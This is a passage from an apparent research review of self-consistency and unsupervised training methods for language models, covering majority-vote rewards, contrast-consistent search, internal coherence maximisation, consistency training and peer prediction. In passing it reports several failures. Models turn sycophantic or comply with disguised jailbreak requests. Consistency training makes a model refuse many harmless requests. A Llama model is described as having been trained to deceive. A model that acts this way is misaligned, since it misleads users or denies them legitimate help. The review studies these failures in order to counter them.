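
The researchers then corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one test, they flipped the rewards of randomly chosen responses. In the other, they flipped about the same share by applying one rule to every question, which marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as right. The table shows the corrected cosine with the ground-truth update.

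| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping 30% of rewards at random doesn't change the direction of the expected update, because a right response still earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the update is only 40% as long and training would be slower and noisier. With the shared rule, every question trains the model to prefer short responses, and at 30% this effect outweighs the reward for being right.

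These results are good evidence that the wrong votes mostly cancelled, but the main comparison excludes questions on which all the samples were wrong, because the ground-truth reward has no effect there. It also excludes questions on which all the samples were right. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 questions, though the votes still changed the model on many of them. Adding the excluded questions back barely changed the corrected cosine, to 0.985, but raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 at that batch size. On the hardest questions, the votes therefore change the model a lot in ways that true answers would not.

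Part of the match may also come from learning to finish an answer, which both rewards encourage. In the first eight steps of training on true answers, the share of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84%.

### Corrections from wrongly answered questions

Cancellation requires many questions, but training on a single wrong answer can also improve the answers to other questions. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the most confident response was mostly wrong. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately, again with the reward for confidence, and tested it on two other problems. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right, although it kept getting its training problem wrong.

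The batch had no other questions to cancel the error, so the training must have had some general effect that helped elsewhere. The two test problems were also unusually easy to correct. They were the same two that the model had learned to answer correctly when it trained on them directly, and its most confident responses to them were usually right from the start. Making the model more confident in general may have been enough to correct them.

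He and colleagues obtained a similar result with majority votes. They picked 32 competition problems on which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the majority answers to all 32 were still wrong, but accuracy on two other competitions had improved. The votes can't have taught the model the right answers to these problems, but it may have learned to finish its responses, or become more confident in methods that work better on other problems. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so other models might not gain similarly.

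### Similar updates, different results

Even if each majority-vote update closely matches the ground-truth update, the two rewards can produce different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each reward, on the same questions in the same order. The table shows the percentage-point gain in MATH-500 accuracy after 20 steps.

| | Majority-vote reward | Ground-truth reward |
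|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Majority answer among 64 samples | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Majority-vote training achieved about 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy that training on true answers did, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-answer accuracy. It mostly made the model give its most common answer more often, as the sharpening theorem predicts, whereas training on true answers changed the most common answer on more questions. Measuring only single-answer accuracy would miss most of this difference.

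Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not reliably close the gap on the hardest problems, so unrelated errors within each batch probably did not cause the gap. The researchers stress that the updates match only locally, at a given point in training, which does not guarantee that the two runs end in the same place. Small differences can accumulate, and each update changes the responses the model learns from next.

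### Repeated questions and shared errors

The findings on disappearing answers and cancelling errors come from different conditions. Hwang and colleagues trained mostly on single questions, where there are no other questions to outweigh a wrong majority vote. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per step for 26 steps, a total of 6,656, which is few enough to draw from their set of 29,000 without repeating any.

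Lin and colleagues trained on small test sets, so the same questions came back many times. If a question's majority answer is wrong in the same way each time, the errors point in roughly the same direction. Over ten visits they can add up to ten times the size of one error, while unrelated errors from ten fresh batches would typically add up to only about three times. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect their result to fail when training keeps returning to the same questions, or when a misconception affects many questions at once.

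Even with fresh questions, their errors did not cancel completely over time. The average cosine between different steps was 0.03 for the errors, 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true gradients, so the total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had been unrelated.

A small shared error can become important if training reinforces it. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* analyses a preference that affects all questions, such as a bias towards one answer. While the model's answers to most questions are still split, a slight bias changes some of the majority votes, and training on those votes strengthens the bias. With three samples per vote and two possible answers, this can happen while the probability of each answer is between about 0.21 and 0.79. Once the model is more confident, the bias has less effect on its answers.

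In this theory, a larger training set makes collapse more likely. Each question gets a smaller share of the training, so the model takes longer to become confident in its separate answers. Every question contributes to the bias, however, so the bias grows as fast as before and has more time to take over. The number of questions in the whole set matters much more than the number in each update. In a test on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back.

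Experiments by He and colleagues fit this account. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions, using 32 questions per update for 600 updates each time. Training was stable with sets of 32 or 128 questions, but with 512 or more, accuracy fell and agreement rose. A large batch can therefore cancel unrelated errors in each update without preventing a shared bias from building up over hundreds of updates. The runs by Wilson and colleagues were too short to show whether the small shared error they measured would have grown this way.

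## Other consistency objectives: internal features, label sets and irrelevant cues

A majority vote compares several answers that a model gives to the same question. Researchers have also optimised for consistency between a statement and its negation inside the model, across a set of labels, and between two versions of a prompt that differ only in something the model should ignore. As with voting, something other than correct answers can satisfy each of these objectives.

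### Contrast-consistent search

A language model may repeat a common misconception even though it has, in some sense, learned the right answer. As the model processes text, each layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, which may contain information that the model's answer does not. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read right answers from the activations without using any known answers.

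Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone no longer separates the two groups. Then they train a probe, here a weighted sum of the activations converted to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability *p*⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability *p*⁻, training minimises the average over all questions of

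loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, like the forecaster who answers 50% to everything. The second term rules this out because it is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. The first term is still needed because a probe that gave 0 to every text would make the second term zero.

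| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although one means "yes" and the other "no". A probe that gets every question wrong therefore has the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues used the true answers to decide which output of each probe to read as "yes". They suggest that statements joined by "and" could settle this without known answers, presumably because joining a true statement to a false one makes a false statement.

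Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after the researchers adjusted them so that each option came up equally often. Probes trained on the true answers reached 83.7%.

The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. One model, UnifiedQA, copied the pattern, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). We would expect this if the probe had found something closer to knowledge than to the model's output, but the other models mostly ignored the misleading questions, so the evidence comes from one model.

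### Arbitrary features fit equally well

Burns and colleagues argue that truth has a special structure, and that few other features in a model are likely to be consistent across negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly.

A probe could assign probabilities by whether a question has an even number of letters, giving 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text if it does, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the loss would be zero.

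Imperfect probes have the same problem. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 to the two texts, swapping the numbers leaves the loss at 0.05 but reverses the answer. Swapping them for any selection of questions therefore reverses those answers without changing the loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a slightly corrected version of the loss.

The theorems show only that these probes exist. A weighted sum of activations may be unable to express most of them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features training finds, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

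They first added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to identify whether a review was positive, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to distinguish the two words perfectly.

In a more realistic version, each prompt included a statement that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

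In another test, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the question being asked. It gave examples in which she identified the topic of a text correctly, except that she always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer about companies, although they did well on other topics. This failure would be hard to notice in practice, since a check on other topics would not reveal it. Two simpler methods remained accurate in this test.

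One of the simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. It does not require probabilities to add up to 1, yet Farquhar and colleagues note that it was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. The two methods also agreed with each other more often than their accuracies would predict. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from comparing paired texts, and little from the consistency rule.

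According to Farquhar and colleagues, Collin Burns has replied that a model will have only a few features with the structure of truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. They also expect more elaborate consistency rules to fail similarly. Such rules would probably exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but a person's mistaken beliefs can be as coherent as the forecaster's invented history.

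This seems right as an argument about what consistency can prove, but it does not show how often another person's beliefs would be more prominent than the truth in ordinary questions. The experiments with Alice do not even establish that the model represents her beliefs because, as the researchers point out, the probe may only detect whether the word at the end of the prompt matches the word Alice used.

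*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a partial remedy, which is to sort the activations into clusters and subtract each cluster's average from the activations in it. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the average difference between them and makes it easier for the probe to find another feature, though the next most prominent one may not be the truth either.

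### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply consistency to labels instead of activations. They give a pretrained model a few thousand unlabelled examples, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and search for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. They call the method internal coherence maximisation (ICM) and score each set of labels by

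score = *α* × (sum over examples of the log-probability of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example, the researchers put the other labelled examples in the model's prompt and record the probability the model assigns to that example's label. A contradiction occurs when, for example, two different answers to one problem are both labelled "true". The constant *α*, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between the two parts.

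Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these favour the harmless option in one pair and the harmful option in the other, so their labels predict one another badly. The other two are the correct labels and their exact reverse. Both follow a single pattern, so consistency narrows the choice to these two but cannot decide between them. Only the model's existing idea of what "harmless" means makes the reversed labels less probable.

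Labels can also score well on mutual predictability without reflecting any knowledge. Suppose that 100 correct labels each have a probability of 0.8 given the others. Their log-probabilities add up to about −22. If every label is "true" instead, the model may assign each one a probability of 0.99, and the sum rises to about −1. This is the same shortcut as giving one answer to every question. The rule against contradictions excludes it when the examples include opposing claims.

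No one can compare every possible set of labels for thousands of examples, so the researchers search step by step:

1. They choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. They pick another example, which may already have a label. They favour unlabelled examples that are logically related to labelled ones.
3. They give it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels.
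4. If this creates a contradiction, they try the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting pair and keep the one with the best score.
5. They keep the changes if the score rises. If it falls, they keep them with a probability that depends on the size of the fall and shrinks as the search goes on.

With their settings, the search accepts a 5-point drop about 61% of the time at the first step, but only about 2% at the thousandth. Accepting drops early lets the search abandon a bad start. When all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

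The table compares the percentage accuracy of Llama models trained on ICM's labels with that of models trained on benchmark or human labels. The figures for CCS overstate its accuracy, because the researchers used the best layer and the better reading of each probe.

| Task | CCS | ICM labels | Benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
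| Recognising true answers (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

On Alpaca, ICM has a modest 2.5-point advantage over labels from one person per example, with majority votes among four people as the test answers. The blog task is more relevant to questions that people cannot judge, since human annotators scored only 60% on it. Wen and colleagues chose it for that reason, not because they wanted a model that guesses gender.

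The results were so close to those from true labels that the researchers suspected a mistake. They repeated the experiment with files that contained no labels, and a colleague reproduced the findings on another model with separate code. But the researchers could not check whether the models' training data included questions from the public benchmarks.

ICM's errors also seem to reflect how the model itself understands a task. Models learned less from true labels randomly corrupted to match ICM's accuracy than from ICM's own labels. This helps explain why ICM works so well, but it also suggests that the remaining errors are systematic, so averaging over many examples does not remove them.

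In the largest test, Wen and colleagues used ICM with pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then used that model to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on the human labels that Anthropic, Claude's developer, uses in production. The two assistants scored about equally on average, though the ICM one did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they are weaker evidence than a test against known answers. Most of the researchers also work at Anthropic.

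Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model to label which of two poems was better, without telling it about this preference. ICM did no better than chance, because it searches for labels that fit the model's existing idea of a good poem, and nothing in that idea favours poems that mention the sun.

Removing the rule against contradictions lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to the method's performance and that the rule mainly prevents this collapse.

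### Tests with more prominent features

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as a solution to the problem that features other than truth can be logically consistent. It is only a partial solution, because if a model can easily recognise the political leaning of a statement, labels based on political leaning will also predict one another well.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested this idea on several methods, including CCS, PCA and a simpler relative of ICM called bootstrapping. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, sees those labels in its prompt, labels the examples again, and so on. The paper used bootstrapping instead of ICM because *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al.) had found that it produced labels about as accurate as ICM's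 with much less compute. That finding also suggests that ICM's elaborate search adds little to its accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues first gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added an irrelevant feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the feature was a character's approval, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to depend on how strongly the model reacts to the feature.

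They then used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. In the prompt, they asked which statements were factually correct, but almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes. Political leaning seems to have been more prominent to the model than correctness.

Two further tests used less convenient data than the usual benchmarks. Most sets of training questions contain about as many true answers as false ones, but a developer looking for malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless examples. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no unsupervised method separated harmless from malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. The second test mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements that have no right answer, and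 the methods were about as confident about the value judgements as about the mathematics.

The researchers also normalised clusters separately in some tests, and did not think the results changed their conclusions. Some of their data are artificial, as they acknowledge, and ICM itself might have done better than its stand-in. But the results weaken the case for trusting either CCS or ICM on new questions just because it did well on standard ones. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure on new questions could go unnoticed, because nobody has the answers that would reveal it.

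### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Models sometimes answer a plain question correctly but change their answer when the user suggests a wrong one, which researchers call sycophancy. They may also refuse a harmful request but comply when it is disguised, for example as a role-play, which is known as a jailbreak. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat both as failures of consistency and train the model to respond to the biased or disguised prompt as it would to the plain one.

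They compare two ways of doing this. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had proposed earlier, the model answers the plain prompt and then learns to give the same answer to the prompt with the cue. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises the average squared difference between the model's activations for the two prompts, over the words they share at the end.

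In both methods, the target comes from the original model and stays fixed during training, whereas the target of a majority-vote reward changes as the model does. A model can't reach the fixed target by giving the same answer to every question, unless its original answers were all the same.

In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers trained five Google models on multiple-choice questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion after training, and its percentage accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion.

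| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

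The four Gemma models avoided the suggestion about 10 to 15 points more often after training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already hard to sway, improved by 3 points with BCT and less than 1 with ACT. Accuracy without a suggestion changed by at most 2.5 points.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 plain questions right, but only 60 when the user suggests a wrong answer. If training makes its answers with the suggestion match its answers to the plain questions, it will get 80 right in both cases. Consistency alone can't raise the score further, because the 20 wrong answers to the plain questions are targets too. The method should therefore restore the accuracy lost to the cue, but it provides no information about which of the original answers were wrong.

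The small gains in plain accuracy in some models need another explanation. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the training may help a model focus on relevant facts or prepare it for multiple-choice questions. Other models lost accuracy, especially with ACT, so the training can also make the original answers slightly worse.

The quality of the target replies greatly affects accuracy. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and much weaker model, its plain accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own fresh replies, plain accuracy fell only to 89.1%.

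The researchers tested jailbreaks in the same way. They kept only training examples in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. The table shows results, in percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
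| Harmful requests answered (WildguardTest) | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

BCT nearly stopped the model answering the harmful requests in ClearHarm, but it also made the model refuse far more harmless ones. The researchers' filter had removed every training target except refusals, so here a model could fit the data well by giving a constant answer, refusing every request. They expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would correct this, and note that milder settings reduced helpfulness less. The two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so the size of the loss in helpfulness is uncertain.

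Similar answers do not require similar activations. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT both reduced sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B, but the methods apparently worked differently. BCT moved the model's activations for the two prompts further apart, while ACT brought them closer together but barely raised the probability of the original reply.

Someone still has to decide which cues are irrelevant. In the sycophancy training, the user's suggestion was always wrong, so ignoring it could only help. Real users are often right, and a model trained to ignore their opinions may also ignore useful corrections. Irpan and colleagues mention the risk that a model will ignore too much, and say their tests for it were not exhaustive.

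### What each method needs besides consistency

CCS needs truth to be the most prominent difference between the paired texts, because its loss doesn't distinguish truth from other differences. ICM has slightly more guidance because the prompt names the concept, but the model must already understand that concept and find it more prominent than competing ones. Consistency training needs a good answer to the plain prompt.

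In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical account of why prior knowledge matters so much for methods like ICM. They measure the coherence of a set of answers by its joint probability under the model, which is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. ICM optimises a close variant in which the probability of each label is conditioned on all the others. In their theory, a search for coherent answers adds no new supervision and relies on what the model learned in pretraining.

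They prove that, when some answers are known, favouring coherent sets of answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of its kind if the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produces the true answers. A pretrained model is a natural choice because it has learned from so much data, but the guarantee weakens as the match gets worse. For training with no known answers, the link to accuracy is still a conjecture.

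A developer can check the requirement of consistency training more easily than those of CCS and ICM. If she sees that a model refuses a plain request for a bomb recipe, and that this is right, she knows it should also refuse a disguised version. Checking whether CCS or ICM has found the truth requires known answers to questions of the same kind, but both methods are meant for questions where she has none.

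## Ways to keep agreement informative during training

Researchers have proposed many changes to majority-vote training to prevent collapse or to stop wrong answers from taking over. Most still compute the reward from the model's own answers, but a few use outside evidence. If the true answer to a question changed but the model stayed the same, a reward computed only from the model's answers would not change, while a reward from a known answer or a working program would. Changes that rely only on the model's answers can delay a failure or make it less likely, but they provide no evidence against a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

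### Weak majorities and minority answers

A majority answer with three of 16 votes is much less likely to be right than one with 15, but both earn a reward of 1. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) propose three changes:

1. Every answer earns some reward, and more frequent answers earn more.
2. If no answer gets at least three of the 16 votes, the update makes all 16 responses less probable.
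3. Questions on which the starting model disagreed with itself count for less throughout training.

The first change protects the runner-up for a while. In the earlier example with 32 responses, "12" appeared 14 times, "15" nine times and nine other answers once each. Under a majority-vote reward, the "15" responses score 0.44 below the average. If each response's reward were instead the share of responses that match it, "12" would get 0.44, "15" would get 0.28 and the others would get 0.03 each. The average would be 0.28, so the update would barely affect "15". But it would make "12" more common, which would raise the average, and later updates would then make "15" less probable. RESTRAIN uses a bell-shaped curve instead of the plain share, but it also favours the leading answer.

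Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 problems from DAPO, the collection on which ordinary majority-vote training collapsed. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Training | All six tests | Four mathematics tests | MMLU science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 34.3 | 58.3 |
| Majority vote | 42.2 | 40.0 | 59.4 |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 | 46.1 | 80.9 |
| RESTRAIN without the third change | 47.7 | 46.3 | 63.8 |
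| True answers | 51.4 | 49.0 | 73.7 |

Averaged over all six tests, RESTRAIN nearly matches training on true answers, as Yu and colleagues emphasise, but this depends on the MMLU result. On the mathematics tests, RESTRAIN closed about two thirds of the gap between majority voting and true answers. Training on mathematics problems is very unlikely to have taught the model so much other science, so part of the MMLU gain may come from better handling of multiple-choice questions.

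RESTRAIN is also sensitive to its settings. A penalty of 1 for weak majorities worked best, and penalties of 2 or 5 sharply lowered accuracy. The researchers compared these settings by test accuracy, which a developer without known answers could not do. A confident wrong majority is still a problem, because RESTRAIN gives it a high reward and a large weight.

Lin and colleagues found that correct minority answers tend to disappear early in training, and designed TTRL-Guard to preserve them for longer. The method tracks how often the majority answer to each question changes. While it changes often, the method reduces the reward for the majority answer and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If one answer becomes dominant after a period of frequent changes, the method skips some of the later updates on that question.

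On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, TTRL-Guard cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Average accuracy over four test sets rose from 24.1% with ordinary majority voting to 29.2%. Accuracy rose less on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (42.3% to 45.5%) and Qwen3-4B (57.6% to 59.7%). By the study's strict count, more than 30 problems still got worse on the Llama model for every one it learned from scratch.

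Smaller updates average out the noise in the votes, as in Hwang and colleagues' theory, so they favour whichever answer leads at the start, right or wrong. Lin and colleagues say their method works best when the model's initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%. A weaker model rarely gives the right answer, so there is little to preserve, while a stronger model's answers conflict on few questions. Settings tuned on one set of questions may also lower accuracy on another.

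Another approach has the model judge the answers instead of counting votes. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, take one response for each distinct answer, summarise its reasoning and have the model choose the most plausible. A right answer can then be chosen even if it appears only once. With this method, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points higher than with majority voting. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that gap is fewer than three problems. The method can help if the model is better at recognising good reasoning than at producing it, but a misconception may affect both.

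### A second wording and a slower teacher

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the majority answer from a source other than the responses being rewarded. In its first method, the model answers a question and a reworded version of it, and the majority answer to each version serves as the target for the other. If an odd phrase in one version leads the model to a wrong answer, the majority answer to the other version may still be right.

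In their second method, the majority answer comes from a teacher, a second copy of the model that changes more slowly. After each step, the parameters of the teacher become

new teacher = *α* × old teacher + (1 − *α*) × current model

With *α* at 0.99, if the model changed suddenly and then stayed the same, the teacher would need about 69 steps to move halfway towards it. If the model began to answer 1 to every question, the teacher would at first still vote for other answers, so the constant answer would receive little reward. However, the teacher would follow a gradual change, because the model is its only source of information.

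The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the MATH problems. Average accuracy over four mathematics tests was 60.3% with either method, the same as with true answers, compared with 58.6% for ordinary majority voting. The gain over majority voting is small, perhaps because ordinary majority voting can stay stable for a long time on MATH.

Zhang and colleagues highlight a model that reached 94% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, beating the model trained on true answers. However, the untrained model scored 28% on GSM8K but 72% on the harder MATH-500, so learning to finish its answers probably accounts for much of the improvement. The methods make sudden collapse harder, but a model would still earn the full reward if it gave the same wrong answer to both wordings of a question, or if its teacher model had already learned that answer from it.

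### Removing the reward for a constant answer

If the target answers are fixed before training, a model can't earn the full reward by giving one answer to every question, unless that answer was already the target everywhere. Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, used fixed targets with a model that solves mazes by generating videos. In each video, a character has to cross a grid to reach a gift without entering a hole, and software extracts its path. The training had two stages:

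1. The original model generated eight videos for each maze. If at least three followed the same path and no other path was as common, the researchers trained the model to reproduce it.
2. The improved model generated new videos, from which the researchers computed a consensus path for each maze. They kept these paths fixed and rewarded the model for following them.

On mazes not used for training, the share of videos with a valid path rose from 59.1% to 66.1% after the first stage and to 95.6% after the second. It reached 98.9% when the second stage rewarded truly valid paths. Taking the most common of ten paths from the original model gave 82.2%, so the training did more than reproduce that model's votes.

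Mazes suit this method because wrong paths tend to differ from video to video. A path that only one of the ten videos followed was valid 24.8% of the time, but a path that at least four followed was valid 90.0% of the time. Agreement was less informative when the model had to colour in an object described in words. Even when all ten videos coloured the same pixel, that pixel belonged to the object only 64.6% of the time. In the mazes, most of the remaining failures involved holes that every video entered, which a reward for agreement can't discourage.

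Ni and colleagues fixed the targets because of the risk of collapse, but did not report a comparison with targets that change during training, so it is unclear how much fixing them helped. The evidence from language models is less encouraging, as fixed targets barely changed accuracy in tests by Yu and colleagues. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on fixed majority answers, accuracy averaged 43.1% over six tests, compared with 42.2% for fresh votes. On a set of synthetic problems, fixed answers did slightly worse (41.4% against 41.8%). Fixed targets remove one incentive to collapse, but any wrong targets stay wrong.

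The reward itself can also account for constant answers. People who run crowdsourcing projects face a similar problem, because they want to pay for honest answers that they cannot check. If they pay workers for agreeing with one another, the workers can all answer "yes" to everything. Rules known as peer prediction instead reward an answer for how informative it is about other people's answers. A simple rule of this kind is

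score = agreement on the same question − agreement between different questions

| System | Same question | Different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 to everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses "yes" or "no" at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always right, and every question has a different answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always wrong, with a different fixed answer to each question | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The constant answer scores 1 − 1 = 0, so this shortcut no longer works. But the last row scores as high as the right answers. A model could also answer every mathematics problem with the first number in it. Its answers would be perfectly repeatable and would vary between questions, so it would score close to 1 without doing any mathematics.

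Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a related rule with language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after it sees another's. The second model earns

score = ln(probability after) − ln(probability before)

If a model's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, the model scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If all the models always give the same answer and the expert already expects it, the estimate doesn't change and the score is zero.

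The researchers prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning no model can expect to gain by answering dishonestly while the others and the expert are honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. The proof assumes all models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related. A second theorem gives an approximate version for large groups of models with different beliefs.

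In these theorems, a model is honest if it reports what it believes. If many of the models share a misconception, reporting it honestly will help predict the other answers and earn a good score. The theorems therefore show that models have a reason to reveal what they know, but they don't guarantee that the models' beliefs are true.

The main training experiment fits this reading. It started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that earlier training had made deceptive. Training on peer-prediction scores restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. That is impressive for such a small expert, but the model presumably knew the right answers before it learned to deceive. Qiu and colleagues also found that peer prediction resisted deception better as the gap between the expert and the other models grew. It still worked when those models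 were more than 100 times larger than the expert, whereas a model that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

### Noticing a fall in accuracy

A developer who has even a few questions with known answers can test the model on them regularly and keep the most accurate version. On DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' model improved for at least 400 steps before it collapsed, so regular testing would have preserved most of its gains. With 100 labelled questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is five percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a fall to almost zero, but a decline from 50% to 45% could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,500 questions.

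As well as tracking accuracy, the developer should compare how often high-agreement and low-agreement answers are right. That difference can vanish while accuracy is still rising, and agreement is then no longer informative. The labelled questions also need to resemble the ones she can't check. If they are all easier, the model may start to fail on the hard questions before its score on the easy ones falls.

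Some warning signs can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues saw agreement jump at the time of the collapse. Lin and colleagues found that majority answers stopped changing before accuracy visibly dropped. But majority answers also stop changing when the model settles on the right ones, so this signal only indicates when to look more closely.

Small training sets are another safeguard. In experiments by He and colleagues, runs with 128 or fewer questions did not collapse, while those with 512 or more did. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on either 40 competition problems or about 17,000, using 40 questions per update in both cases. Accuracy rose and stayed high with the small set, both on those problems and on a different competition, but rose and then fell with the large set.

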